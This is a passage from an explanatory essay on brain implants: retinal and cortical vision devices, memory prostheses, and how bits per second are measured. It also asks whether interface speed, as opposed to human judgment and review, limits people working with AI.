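Holz, Le Mer and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD*, report results from 38 people at 17 sites in five European countries. After a year, 32 were still available for testing. Of these, 26 could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart than before, and the average gain with the glasses was 24.5 letters. At home, 27 used the device to read letters, numbers or words.

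Without magnification, participants' average sharpness of vision was 20/417, meaning a person with this vision must be 20 feet from something that a healthy eye could make out from 417 feet. This is almost exactly the limit set by pixels 0.1 mm wide. Participants did better when they zoomed in, by up to twelve times, but they saw less of the page at once.

The trial had no control group. Science Corporation designed it and analysed the data, though an independent board reviewed the results. Half the participants had a serious adverse event, most often raised pressure in the eye, and most of these events cleared up within two months. A questionnaire about daily life showed no clear change, but the trial was too small to detect one reliably.

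PRIMA still did much better than earlier retinal implants, which Neurotech Reports says gave people little more than a sense of light and the rough position of objects. Holz and colleagues attribute part of the difference to where the current goes. Argus II, the implant that Second Sight stopped supporting, also excited fibres from distant parts of the retina, so users saw light in the wrong places. PRIMA avoids this by exciting cells at an earlier stage, before those fibres begin. Science Corp won the right to sell PRIMA in 30 European countries in July 2026 and is seeking approval in the United States (Stan 2026, *Science Corp raises $400m for its PRIMA vision implant*).

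### Touch and spots of light

Devices that directly stimulate the cortex bypass the eye, the ear and the nerves, so they could help more people, but they also lose all the processing that happens along the way. The best results have been for touch. Sharlene Flesher and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh put two small electrode arrays into the touch area of Nathan Copeland, who is paralysed from the chest down. In 2016 they reported that he felt the pulses as pressure or tingling in his own hand. When they connected the arrays to sensors on a robotic hand, he correctly identified which of its fingers someone was pressing about 84% of the time, without looking.

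In 2021 the group tested whether touch helped him control a robotic arm with his brain signals. With touch, his median time to pick up and move an object fell from 20.9 to 10.2 seconds. Much of the time saved was in grasping, because he no longer had to judge by eye whether the hand was holding the object. One person's results can't show how common this benefit would be, but they do show that reading from the brain and writing to it can work together in one task.

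A small current in the visual cortex produces a phosphene, a spot of light that seems to come from outside the body. *The Next Frontier for Brain Implants Is Artificial Vision* (Mullin, 2024) describes a blind man with an implant, Bussard, who sees people and objects as white and iridescent dots, like "blips on a radar screen". By then, researchers in Spain had given similar implants to four people, and six had received Orion, an implant made by Cortigent. According to BrightFocus, a charity that funds eye disease research, users of such devices have some crude vision and can play a game like Pac-Man.

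Phosphenes may not combine into a picture the way pixels do. The vOICe's *Think different* makes this case, though its author sells a rival device that turns images into sound. Independent evidence supports it. In 2020 Michael Beauchamp and colleagues stimulated several electrodes together in the shape of a letter, and people saw separate blobs or one large blob. When the team swept the current along the outline, as if drawing the letter on someone's palm, sighted and blind participants recognised it. Ta Nea reports that a 2024 University of Washington study also cast doubt on sharp vision from cortical implants, because stimulating an electrode doesn't produce anything like a pixel. Each neuron in the visual cortex responds to a small pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, rather than to a point of light.

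### Blindsight

Neuralink's Blindsight would use the same principle, with the company's flexible threads and surgical robot. A camera in a pair of glasses would send images wirelessly to an implant that stimulates the visual cortex. Musk says the vision will at first look like "Atari graphics" but could eventually exceed normal sight and include infrared, ultraviolet and radar.

No person has received Blindsight, Neuralink's implant for restoring sight. The FDA gave it "breakthrough device" status in September 2024, which speeds up its review but doesn't authorise a human trial. In March 2025 Musk promised a first human implant by the end of that year, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*. In January 2026 Neuralink said it was ready and waiting for regulators. In early December Musk wrote that the first implant was coming "soon", without giving a date or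 identifying a patient, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk confirma que "pronto" llegará el chip cerebral de Neuralink* (2026).

The published results come from monkeys. In June 2025 Neuralink's engineer Joseph O'Doherty said that about two times in three, one monkey moved its eyes towards where an artificial flash should have appeared. That suggests the monkey saw something, but doesn't show that it could recognise a shape. Neuralink hasn't published the device's detailed specifications.

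### How much the brain has to learn

All these devices produce signals that differ from natural ones, and users improve as their brains adapt. People who receive a cochlear implant often describe the first sounds as beeps or robotic voices, and speech becomes clearer over months. In the PRIMA trial, 20 of 35 people had gained ten letters after six months, and 26 of 32 had after a year. Practice with the zoom probably explains some of the improvement.

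This adaptation works best when the brain can match the new signal to something it already knows. Adults who lost their hearing after learning to speak usually do well with a cochlear implant. People born deaf who get their first implant as adults usually understand much less speech. Anu Sharma and colleagues found in 2002 that the hearing areas of deaf children's brains developed most normally when the children received implants before about age three and a half. Musk says that Blindsight will let even people who were born blind see. The results with hearing make this the least secure of his promises, because the visual cortex of someone born blind has never learned to interpret images and has often taken on other functions.

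An AI that wrote to the brain in an entirely new code would also depend on the person learning that code. Adults might come to understand it with practice, as they learn to read Braille, but they would be studying a new language rather than receiving ready-made thoughts.

### Helping memory

Memory implants come closest to putting anything other than a sensation into the brain. *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling* (2014) explains that, unlike an artificial eye or ear, a memory prosthesis both takes its input from the brain and sends its output there. In the hippocampus, signals pass from area CA3 to area CA1. Theodore Berger's group damaged this link in rats and built a chip that recorded from CA3, predicted how CA1 should respond and stimulated CA1 to match. According to *Memory Prosthesis* (2019), the rats then succeeded at a memory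 task over 90% of the time, compared with under 50% without the chip.

Robert Hampson and colleagues brought the method to people in 2018, working with patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus to locate the source of their seizures. They modeled how each patient's CA1 responded when the patient remembered something successfully, then used stimulation to reinforce that pattern in new trials. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* (2026) reports an improvement of about 35% in eight patients, but notes that nobody has established how far it extends to larger groups or other tasks. Steady high-frequency stimulation of the hippocampus, by contrast, often makes memory worse.

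The 2018 model did not account for what the patients were remembering. *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Roeder, She and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to do so with 14 patients. The researchers recorded each patient's neurons during 150 trials with pictures of animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles, and used a model to extract a four-second pattern for each category. In a later session they delivered, for example, the "animal" pattern while the patient looked at a picture of an animal, and then tested which pictures the patient recognised.

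Memory changed significantly in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and category, with almost two improvements for each loss. Nearly all the gains came from people with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain. In that group, 37.9% of combinations changed, with more than four improvements for each loss. These results are discouraging for healthy people who want a better memory. The researchers say the patterns they derived weren't very accurate.

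Even a perfect version wouldn't load new facts. The patients saw every picture, and the stimulation helped their brains store what they saw. To teach someone that Canberra is the capital of Australia without telling them, a device would have to connect what that person already knows about cities, countries and governments, which each brain represents in its own way. *Advances in neuroprostheses* (2026) explains that long-term memory forms gradually as the hippocampus and cortex exchange signals and synapses grow stronger. The review calls current memory devices "still largely exploratory".

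### Reading and writing compared

The closest anyone has come to sending a word into the cortex is a 2014 experiment in which Carles Grau and colleagues sent the greetings "hola" and "ciao" from a person in India to people in France. They turned the letters into ones and zeros, then used magnetic pulses to make the receivers see a flash of light, called a phosphene, for each one and nothing for each zero. The receivers reported what they saw. The flashes carried the word as Morse code would, and none of the receivers felt a greeting arrive in their mind. Even the easiest of the four levels that Urban and Naam described, in which an answer appears as text in the mind's eye, is not yet possible.

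| What passes through the device | Reading from the brain | Writing to the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Movement and touch | Control of a cursor or robotic arm | Pressure or tingling in a hand |
| Words | Over 99% right when one man copied sentences aloud | Speech as sound, through the nerve from the ear |
| Images | Not yet a way to communicate | Letters through the retina, spots and simple shapes through the cortex |
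| Ideas | Gist of a story from hours of fMRI data | None |
| Skills | None | None |

Part of the gap between reading from the brain and writing to it comes from how researchers develop each kind of system. Harrell's speech decoder learned from recordings, which researchers could reuse to test new algorithms without involving him. To learn how to write to the brain, researchers have to stimulate someone's brain, ask what they noticed and try again. Sixty electrodes that can each be on or off allow 2⁶⁰ patterns, or about a billion billion, before anyone varies the strength or timing. Researchers can ignore nearly all of these patterns where the brain has a map, but they don't know where to start with things it doesn't map, such as ideas.

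Researchers could record the brain activity that accompanies an idea and play it back, as Roeder and colleagues did with categories of pictures. But that only works for ideas the person has already had, and today's electrodes would reproduce only a tiny part of the pattern. Skills are harder still, and some researchers argue that nobody could upload them because they depend on the body as well as the brain.

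Better hardware might help devices put information into the brain. Science Corporation is developing an interface in which lab-grown neurons link the electronics to the brain. If those neurons formed working synapses, they could deliver signals to individual cells much as the brain's own neurons do. Engineers would still need to know which cells to target and what signals to send.

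## How much information can pass between a person and a machine each second?

Comparing a cursor, a speech decoder and a retinal chip requires a common unit because they do such different jobs. Engineers use the bit, the information in a choice between two equally likely options, such as a coin toss. Two bits pick out one option from four, and three pick out one from eight. In general, a choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits, so a letter of the alphabet carries log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits, if all letters are equally likely.

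Predictable choices carry less information. When an English word starts with "q", the "u" that follows adds almost none. According to *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits*, a letter of English text carries only 1.0 to 1.5 bits on average, because readers can guess much of the text from what came before.

People often confuse two quantities measured in bits per second. Interface bandwidth is how much neural signal a device can record or deliver each second. Throughput is how much information a person conveys or takes in each second during a task. An implant that samples 1,024 electrodes 10,000 times a second and stores each sample as 10 bits records about 100 million bits a second, while Neuralink's fastest user has conveyed about 11 bits a second.

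### From accuracy to bits

A speller that picks the right letter 90% of the time conveys less than 4.7 bits per letter, because whoever reads the output can't be sure of any letter. The usual correction comes from Jonathan Wolpaw's group, which published it in 1998:

B = log₂ V + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P) / (V − 1)]

Here V is the number of options, P is the chance that the system picks the right one, and B is the number of bits per selection. For a 26-letter speller at 90% accuracy, this gives

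B = 4.70 − 0.14 − 0.80 ≈ 3.8

The first term is the information a perfect selection would convey. The other two subtract the uncertainty that remains after a letter appears, since the letter is probably right but the user may have meant any of the other 25. At 50% accuracy the speller conveys 1.4 bits per selection, and at one in 26, the rate of pure guessing, it conveys none. Multiplying B by the number of selections per second gives the information transfer rate. For example, a speller that conveys 3.8 bits per selection and makes one selection every two seconds transfers 1.9 bits a second.

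The formula assumes that a person is equally likely to want any option and that errors fall evenly on the wrong ones. Neither assumption holds for spelling in English, and the first can inflate a result several times over. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a participant with a spinal cord injury who typed 110 characters a minute by trying to move paralysed fingers, with 1.6% of words wrong. That speed would be 8.6 bits a second if all 26 letters were equally likely, but it is 2.4 bits a second at 1.3 bits per letter, a common estimate for English.

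### What Neuralink's score measures

Neuralink measures bits per second with a game called Webgrid. One square of a grid lights up, the player moves the cursor there and clicks, and another square lights up. The grid has 30 × 30 squares, according to *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* on the fan site ElonX, so each hit picks one square out of 900 and carries almost 10 bits.

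Stanford researchers who tested implants in three people in 2017 calculated this kind of score as

bit rate = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) / seconds

where N is the number of squares. Each mistake cancels a hit, much as a typist loses a keystroke by having to delete a letter. If Neuralink calculates its score the same way, 8 to 10 bits a second means 49 to 61 net hits a minute, or about one a second.

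The Stanford participants reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits a second, Popular Science reports. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) reports that Noland Arbaugh reached 4.6 in his first session, which the company called a world record, and later 8.0. When the threads slipped out of his brain, his daily best fell to about 2, then rose to around 8 after the software changes. According to Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026), the company's record was 10.39 until October 2026, when three participants beat it and one of them, P15, set the current record of 11.32.

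P15's record is above the 8 to 10 bits per second that Neuralink gives for able-bodied people using a mouse, but this compares one person's best run with other people's ordinary ones. The best mouse score inside Neuralink is 17.1, according to ElonX, though on a larger grid of 35 × 35 squares. Chip.pl also warns that laboratories use different tasks and formulas, so their scores can't be ranked reliably against each other.

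A more basic limitation is that the game shows players where to click, so they convey nothing of their own and the score measures how well they follow instructions. Ordinary computer use also offers far fewer options than the game's 900 squares. Clicking one of five buttons conveys at most 2.3 bits, however precisely the person can point. Neuralink's new "teleporting" cursor saves time by recognising the object a person wants and jumping straight to it, but a jump to one of 30 icons still conveys less than 5 bits.

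Paradromics' result from sheep looks far better, at more than 200 bits a second. Paradromics describes it in *Think Fast* as over 20 times faster than the first reported performance of systems such as Neuralink's. According to a Paradromics conference poster (2026), its researchers played tones of different pitches to sheep and trained a neural network to identify each tone from activity on 421 channels in the hearing area of the brain, 10 to 60 milliseconds after the tone began. The two examples on the poster scored 204 and 232 bits a second.

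The sheep didn't choose the tones, so these scores can't be compared with a person's throughput. A microphone next to the sheep would have scored even higher. The scores do show that the implant can pick up a lot of detail about a sound very quickly, which is useful evidence about the hardware. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) similarly distinguishes between what a device records, what a decoder can extract from the recording, and what a person selects and confirms. Paradromics measured how much a decoder could extract.

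### Words a decoder can't say

Error rates for speech decoders leave out the words that the system can't produce at all. In September 2026 Jayalath and colleagues, a group at Oxford, proposed a measure that counts them, open-vocabulary mutual information (OVMI):

OVMI = C(S) × I(X; Y | X ∈ S)

S is the decoder's vocabulary, X is the word the person wants to say, and Y is the word the decoder outputs. C(S) is the chance that X is in the vocabulary. The second factor is the average information Y gives about X when X is in the vocabulary. If every word is equally likely and errors are spread evenly, this factor equals Wolpaw's B.

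In one example, a person might want to communicate any of 1,000 equally likely words. One system has a 50-word vocabulary and never makes a mistake, while another covers all 1,000 words but gets only half of them right.

- The 50-word system conveys log₂ 50 = 5.64 bits whenever it has the right word, but it has the right word only 5% of the time. Its OVMI is 0.05 × 5.64 = 0.28 bits.
- The 1,000-word system always has the word. Wolpaw's formula with V = 1,000 and P = 0.5 gives 3.98 bits.

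Judged by accuracy, the 50-word system is twice as good. Judged by OVMI, it conveys a fourteenth as much.

Some words are more common than others, so the group took word frequencies from British film and television subtitles. With these frequencies, a perfect decoder would convey 9.77 bits per word. Under Wolpaw's assumption that all words are equally likely, the figure for a perfect 125,000-word decoder would be 16.9 bits. The table shows each system's OVMI as a share of the maximum, for general English and for a list of 36 core words used in communication aids.

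| System | Vocabulary | General English | Core words for communication aids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis implant, 2024 | 125,000 | 93.7% | 97.5% |
| Stanford implant, 2023 | 125,000 | 72.0% | 76.2% |
| Stanford implant, 2023 | 50 | 6.4% | 40.4% |
| San Francisco implant, 2021 | 50 | 4.7% | 30.7% |
| San Francisco implant, 2021, single words, no language model | 50 | 2.4% | 16.5% |
| Austin fMRI, 2023 | 6,867 | 3.6% | 6.2% |
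| MEG, LibriBrain100 recordings | 50 | 2.4% | 7.3% |
| MEG, ten hours per listener | 50 | 1.8% | 5.9% |
| MEG, many listeners with little data each | 50 | 0.3% | 1.4% |

The Stanford rows show that the error rate alone can be misleading. The larger vocabulary had a higher error rate than the small one (23.8% against 9.1%) but conveyed eleven times as much general English, as measured by OVMI. The small vocabulary does much better on the core words because the researchers chose it for patients' everyday needs.

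OVMI also has limitations. It doesn't account for paraphrase, though someone whose decoder lacks "thirsty" can still ask for water. It treats each word independently, so "Kingdom" counts in full even right after "United". The non-invasive scores come from decoding speech that people heard, which isn't yet a way to communicate. Most published studies report only overall accuracy, so the group had to assume that each decoder was equally accurate for every word.

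OVMI also leaves out speed, but multiplying it by words per second gives a rate in bits per second. Casey Harrell's 2024 system conveyed 9.16 bits per word at about 32 words a minute, or 4.9 bits a second. By the same measure, someone speaking at 150 words a minute would convey about 24. Neuralink's cursor record is more than twice Harrell's figure, but few people would choose a cursor for conversation. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the cursor score is based on selecting squares and Harrell's is based on words.

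In a faster speech result from Neuralink, one VOICE participant reached 75 words a minute, half the speed of ordinary speech, with 5.8% errors in their first week, according to *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT. Even without errors, that would be about 12 bits a second, estimated from word frequencies in subtitles. Building on this result, Musk promised on 30 October 2026 that output from Neuralink's devices would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years", as El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) reports.

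### How fast people speak, read and type

The best-known figure for speech is 39 bits a second. Christophe Coupé and colleagues obtained it in 2019 by recording native speakers of 17 languages reading the same short texts aloud. They counted syllables per second, then used large collections of text to estimate how much information each syllable carries given the one before it. Syllables carry about 8 bits in Vietnamese and about 5 in Basque, but languages with less information per syllable tend to be spoken faster, so the number of bits per second is about the same.

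That figure covers only the words. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites telephone systems that keep speech intelligible at 4,750 bits a second, over a hundred times as much. The rest of the signal carries the speaker's voice, tone and accent, and much that the listener never notices.

Estimates for reading run from 28 to 45 bits a second. An adult reads English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, so the rate depends on how many bits each word is assumed to carry. It is 39 bits a second at 9.77 bits a word, which treats each word on its own, and 26 at five letters a word and 1.3 bits a letter, which takes context into account. At the same 1.3 bits a letter, talking at 150 words a minute conveys about 16 bits a second, less than half of Coupé's figure.

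In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a survey in *Neuron*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology collected information rates for many activities and concluded that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. A good typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or ten keystrokes a second, and they estimate that English carries about one bit per character because its letters are predictable. They argue that typists rely on this predictability, since copying random letters slows them down a great deal.

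Puzzles and memory contests avoid the problem of language. A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. Someone who solves it blindfolded must memorize the whole arrangement first, and a record-holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits a second. The order of a shuffled pack of cards contains 226 bits, and a memory champion memorized one in under 13 seconds, or 18 bits a second.

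| Activity | Bits per second | What the count assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Davis speech implant, 2024 | 4.9 | Each word on its own |
| Mouse, grid game | 8–10 | All squares equally likely |
| Typing English | 10 | One bit per character |
| Neuralink record, grid game | 11.3 | All squares equally likely |
| Memorising a Rubik's cube | 12 | All arrangements equally likely |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 18 | All orders equally likely |
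| Reading English | 28–45 | Depends on how much context the reader uses |
| Speech, 17 languages | 39 | Each syllable follows from the one before |

Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits a second is a round number for a range of roughly 5 to 50. Musk's estimate of the human peak, 100 bits a second, is at least double any rate in their survey.

### What the ten bits leave out

Zheng and Meister count only what changes the outcome of the task. In Jiang's typing example, hitting a different key counts because it changes the text, but hitting the same key harder or blinking between keystrokes doesn't. Turning one face of a Rubik's cube takes a steady grip, coordinated fingers and constant small corrections by touch, but counts as a single decision.

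Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, who study how the brain controls movement, objected in 2025 that this leaves out most of what the nervous system does. A passenger standing on a moving bus constantly adjusts leg and back muscles without thinking about it. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 muscle groups each make five adjustments a second, with four possible strengths for each adjustment. That is 200 bits a second to stay upright. The true figure could be lower, because muscles work together and one adjustment partly predicts the next, but it would be hard to bring the estimate down to 10.

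Zheng and Meister leave such adjustments out because they want to measure the speed of deliberate choice, which they assign to an "inner brain", separate from the "outer brain" that handles fast streams of sensation and movement. Their critics want to measure the information that the whole system uses to control the body. Both are reasonable measures, but anyone who makes a claim about how fast "the brain" works should say which one they mean. The difference also matters for devices, because someone who tells an AI what to do needs to convey only choices, whereas someone who walks with a robotic exoskeleton needs either an interface that carries the fast corrections or a machine that makes them itself.

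The survey's most striking comparison is between 10 bits a second of behaviour and about a billion entering the senses, a ratio of 100 million to one. The billion comes mostly from the eye, where about six million cones, the cells used for colour and fine detail, can each signal around 270 bits a second. The comparison has a related weakness, because the billion includes everything the cones could signal, useful or not, while the 10 bits include only what is relevant to the task.

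The gap shrinks if researchers measure further along the visual pathway. Kristin Koch and colleagues recorded from the cells that send signals out of a guinea pig's retina and estimated that the whole retina transmits 875,000 bits a second. Xie and Alanwar report that scaling this up to the million fibres of the human optic nerve gives about 10 million bits a second. The ratio is then still a million to one. Xie and Alanwar consider estimates of this kind accurate only to about a factor of ten.

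All the human rates come from people using their hands, mouths and eyes, and a person's typing speed doesn't show how fast they think. Jiang accepts that the rates leave open whether the brain holds a faster stream of plans or meanings that never reaches the muscles, and calls the size of any such stream an empirical question.

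## Is the interface what limits people who work with AI?

Advocates of merging claim that a faster link to the computer would let people contribute more when working with a fast AI. In McConaghy's plan, the silicon half of the joint mind starts weak because it is "bottlenecked by bandwidth", and gains power as the bandwidth rises. But a faster link would help much with a particular task only if communicating with the machine takes up a large part of the time. If most of the time goes on deciding what to ask for or judging the answer, a person with a perfect link will be almost as slow as before.

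### What a faster link can save

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much a job speeds up when they improve one part of it:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the time that the improved part originally took, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole job gets. If the job used to take an hour, the rest still takes 1 − p hours and the improved part now takes p/s hours, so S is 1 divided by the sum of those two times.

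Suppose a lawyer spends an hour on a 240-word letter. Typing it at 40 words a minute takes six minutes, and documents appear on her screen as soon as she opens them, so entering and receiving information takes about 10% of the hour. Reading counts as thinking here, because she reads only as fast as she understands. With an infinitely fast interface, p/s is zero and S is 1/0.9, or 1.11, so she would finish in 54 minutes. Dictating at 150 words a minute would let her finish in just under 56 minutes.

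Before his implant, Casey Harrell typed 6.3 words a minute with a head-controlled mouse. At that speed, the same 240 words take 38 minutes. If he were writing to a friend and needed ten minutes to decide what to say, typing would take up about 80% of his time, and an infinitely fast interface would make him about five times as fast. At the 56 words a minute he averages with his implant, he would finish in 14 minutes instead of 48.

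| Share of time spent on the interface | Interface twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5 |

The same calculation applies to AI tools. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives an example from chip design, in which writing a candidate design takes 20% of the time. An AI that writes 20 times faster makes the whole job only 1.235 times faster. Amdahl's law assumes that each step waits for the one before, but steps in real work often overlap. Someone can check one draft while the AI writes the next, which saves time even if the amount of work stays the same. But overlap can also mean that speeding up a step saves no time, as when a draft would have been ready before a scheduled review anyway.

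Advocates of merging can reasonably reply that the interface matters more as AI does more of the work, because communication then takes up a larger share of the time. Suppose an AI does 48 of the lawyer's 54 minutes of thinking almost instantly, leaving her six minutes of deciding and checking. If giving the AI its instructions still takes six minutes, the job takes 12, and a perfect interface would double her speed. But checking may take longer. If deciding and checking take her 18 minutes, the job takes 24, and a perfect interface would make her only 1.33 times as fast.

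### Where the time goes once AI does the writing

Software development is a good place to find out which of these happens, because AI already writes much of the code and companies log every step. Developers submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before it joins the main version of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests each engineer merged.

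The company got there in ten months, but the number of human reviewers grew much more slowly than the number of changes. By the end, it was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| All pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
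| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Each reviewer's load doubled, and most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. The company kept up by letting more code skip human review rather than by reviewing code faster.

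The developers chose when to start using AI, so He and colleagues can't be sure how much of the extra output it caused. Their main estimate is that AI made the same person about 1.5 times as productive by this count, but stricter methods gave much smaller figures. The review figures are simple counts, so they don't depend on that estimate. The share of changes that developers later undid didn't rise, which suggests that quality didn't fall sharply, although this measure misses many defects. The study covered only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

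He and colleagues conclude that human attention and judgment become the bottleneck once writing code takes little effort. They didn't time each step of the reviewers' work, but it is hard to see how an implant would have helped. A screen can show all 61 lines of a typical change at once. The slow part is working out what the code does, how it affects the rest of the program and whether anyone needs it. The study supports the premise that people who can't keep up lose influence, because this company did hand decisions to machines. But it counts against the premise that they can't keep up because their connection to the computer is slow.

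People elsewhere report the same pressure. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large multinational software company. Among those who had reviewed code before AI tools arrived, 56% said that keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. Most people who used AI for reviews thought it made them faster and better reviewers. But AI users had slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't use it, possibly because overloaded reviewers are the most likely to try it. These are people's own impressions, and only about 9% of those the researchers contacted responded.

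Some of the trouble does look like a communication problem. Among reviewers, 42% said they now spent more time on poorly explained changes, and 25% said they spent less. But 49% said that authors were more often unable to explain a change, and 26% said this happened less often. One reviewer described asking authors about a choice and being told that the AI had made it and they had left it alone. A direct link between the author's and reviewer's brains wouldn't help in that case, because the author doesn't know why the choice was made.

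Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, turns this pattern into a model based on Amdahl's law. Someone working with an AI has to specify the task, divide it up, check the results and correct them. Each of these steps takes effort in proportion to the size of the task, unless the AI can guess everything the person wants. This proportionality is an assumption, not a finding, and Liang accepts that automatic tests, or an AI that learns during the task, could break it.

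The model does show another way to save people's time. In one of Liang's simulations, an AI that could infer 90% of what the person wanted cut human effort to about a seventh. An AI that knows its user well can therefore make a slow interface much less limiting without new hardware, though the user depends on its guesses being right. In exploratory work, people often discover what they want only when they see a draft, so until then they have no finished intention to transmit, even through a faster interface.

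### The case that the brain is the limit

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument against implants as a route to superhuman intelligence in chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought healthy people could get most of the benefits by using their eyes and hands with a computer outside the body, at much less risk and expense. The eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and the visual cortex is adapted to interpret them. Sending more data wouldn't make people think much faster unless engineers also upgraded the parts of the brain that make sense of it. Those parts are nearly the whole brain, so the upgrade would amount to building an artificial one. Anyone who could do that would already have human-level AI, which could run just as well on a computer outside the skull.

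Bostrom also doubted that people could download knowledge from one another, because brains don't store it in a standard format, according to *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of the chapter.

His point about the eye is much stronger for information going into the brain than for information coming out. People speak at roughly 40 bits a second, hundreds of thousands of times less than the eye delivers, so output seems to have plenty of room for improvement. Two later critics argue that it has less than it seems.

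*Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), by the neurologist Mijail Serruya, responds to investors who expect consumer brain implants to make people cleverer. Serruya compares humans with bonobos, which have similar eyes, ears and hands, and vocal tracts that could make a similar range of sounds. Humans differ in the circuits between input and output, including a more elaborate prefrontal cortex and specialised areas for language. He argues that even a perfect Neuralink would therefore not make a bonobo think like a human.

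Someone like McConaghy could reply that the implant would connect the bonobo to an AI far cleverer than itself. It would, and the bonobo could ask for fruit more quickly, while the AI might find better ways to get it. But the bonobo would still have little influence, because it couldn't judge any plan too complicated for it to follow. The comparison is less convincing for people who can already follow the plan but are slow to respond. It also leaves out how much humans gain by sharing thoughts through language, which is partly an improvement in communication, though one that needed new brain circuits.

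Jiang disputes the assumption that a person's output will grow in step with the device's capacity. Recording more neurons lets a decoder detect more brain states, but many of those states are not messages. Someone may have several words in mind and choose one, or get ready to reach for a cup and then decide against it. A decoded state counts as something a person has said only when they recognise it, accept it and are willing to answer for it. A better decoder gives the person more candidates to approve, so Jiang expects large gains at first and much smaller ones later.

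An adult reads about 238 words a minute and speaks about 150. If a decoder produced every sentence instantly and the user read each one before sending it, the user could communicate at most roughly 1.6 times as fast as by speaking. Going faster would mean sending sentences unread, which is fine for small talk, but a person instructing a powerful AI has more reason to check.

A 2019 experiment with EEG shows that extracting more information doesn't always help the user. In *World's fastest brain-computer interface*, people chose among 32 targets on a screen, each with its own flicker pattern. The system could extract an average of 701 bits a minute about the patterns people were seeing, but people could use it to convey only 183. The best participant's signal carried 1,262 bits a minute and the worst one's 364, yet they conveyed only 200 and 153. In this case the limit came from the design,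 because choosing one of 32 targets every 1.5 seconds can't convey more than 200 bits a minute, even with better sensors.

Jiang also argues that nobody will upload a skill such as playing the piano. A pianist's brain activity fits that pianist's hands, muscles and years of practice. Copying it into someone else would give them commands for a body they don't have. Cycling likewise depends on constant corrections that link sight, balance and posture to the way a particular bicycle moves. Stimulation might speed up practice by giving clearer feedback, but the learner's brain and body would still have to adjust to each other. Jiang limits the argument to physical skills and leaves open whether a device could write facts or abstract ideas into the brain.

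### What the critics may be missing

Counting bits can make a rich activity look trivial. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle imagines a fairground game called CAT DOG BASKETBALL. A player sees a picture on a screen and throws a ball into the left hoop for a cat or the right hoop for a dog. Each picture requires a one-bit decision. A paralysed player could say "left" and have a robot throw the ball, but would miss almost everything that makes the game fun, such as aiming, feeling the ball and seeing it drop in.

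Zheng and Meister suggest in their survey, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, that blind people could hear a spoken description of their surroundings, and that people with paralysis could give an exoskeleton a few voice commands. Angle replies that such aids are useful, but that no sighted person would swap their vision for a narrator. By his estimate, describing a person's posture quite coarsely takes about 465 bits a second (14 groups of joints, ten positions each, ten times a second). Someone who wants to move their own arm, and not just have a machine move it, needs a link that can carry that kind of detail.

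His defence of high-bandwidth implants, which his company makes, concerns experience and control of the body. He largely agrees with the survey about the speed of decisions, and writes that its findings seem to overturn the idea that a slow connection holds people back. He adds that even a slow message may need a detailed recording, just as a speed camera needs a sharp image to read the few characters on a number plate. More electrodes can therefore make a decoder more accurate without making its user think faster.

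The brain might also produce plans or ideas much faster than behaviour reveals. Most people have felt they grasped an idea all at once, then needed several minutes to explain it. If the idea really is there in full detail, an implant might get it out sooner. But evidence from tasks that barely involve the muscles is discouraging, since memory champions take in a pack of cards at only about 18 bits a second. Telling an AI what to do is a conscious task, and Britton Sauerbrei, who has criticised the survey for leaving out unconscious control of the body, still called its findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025).

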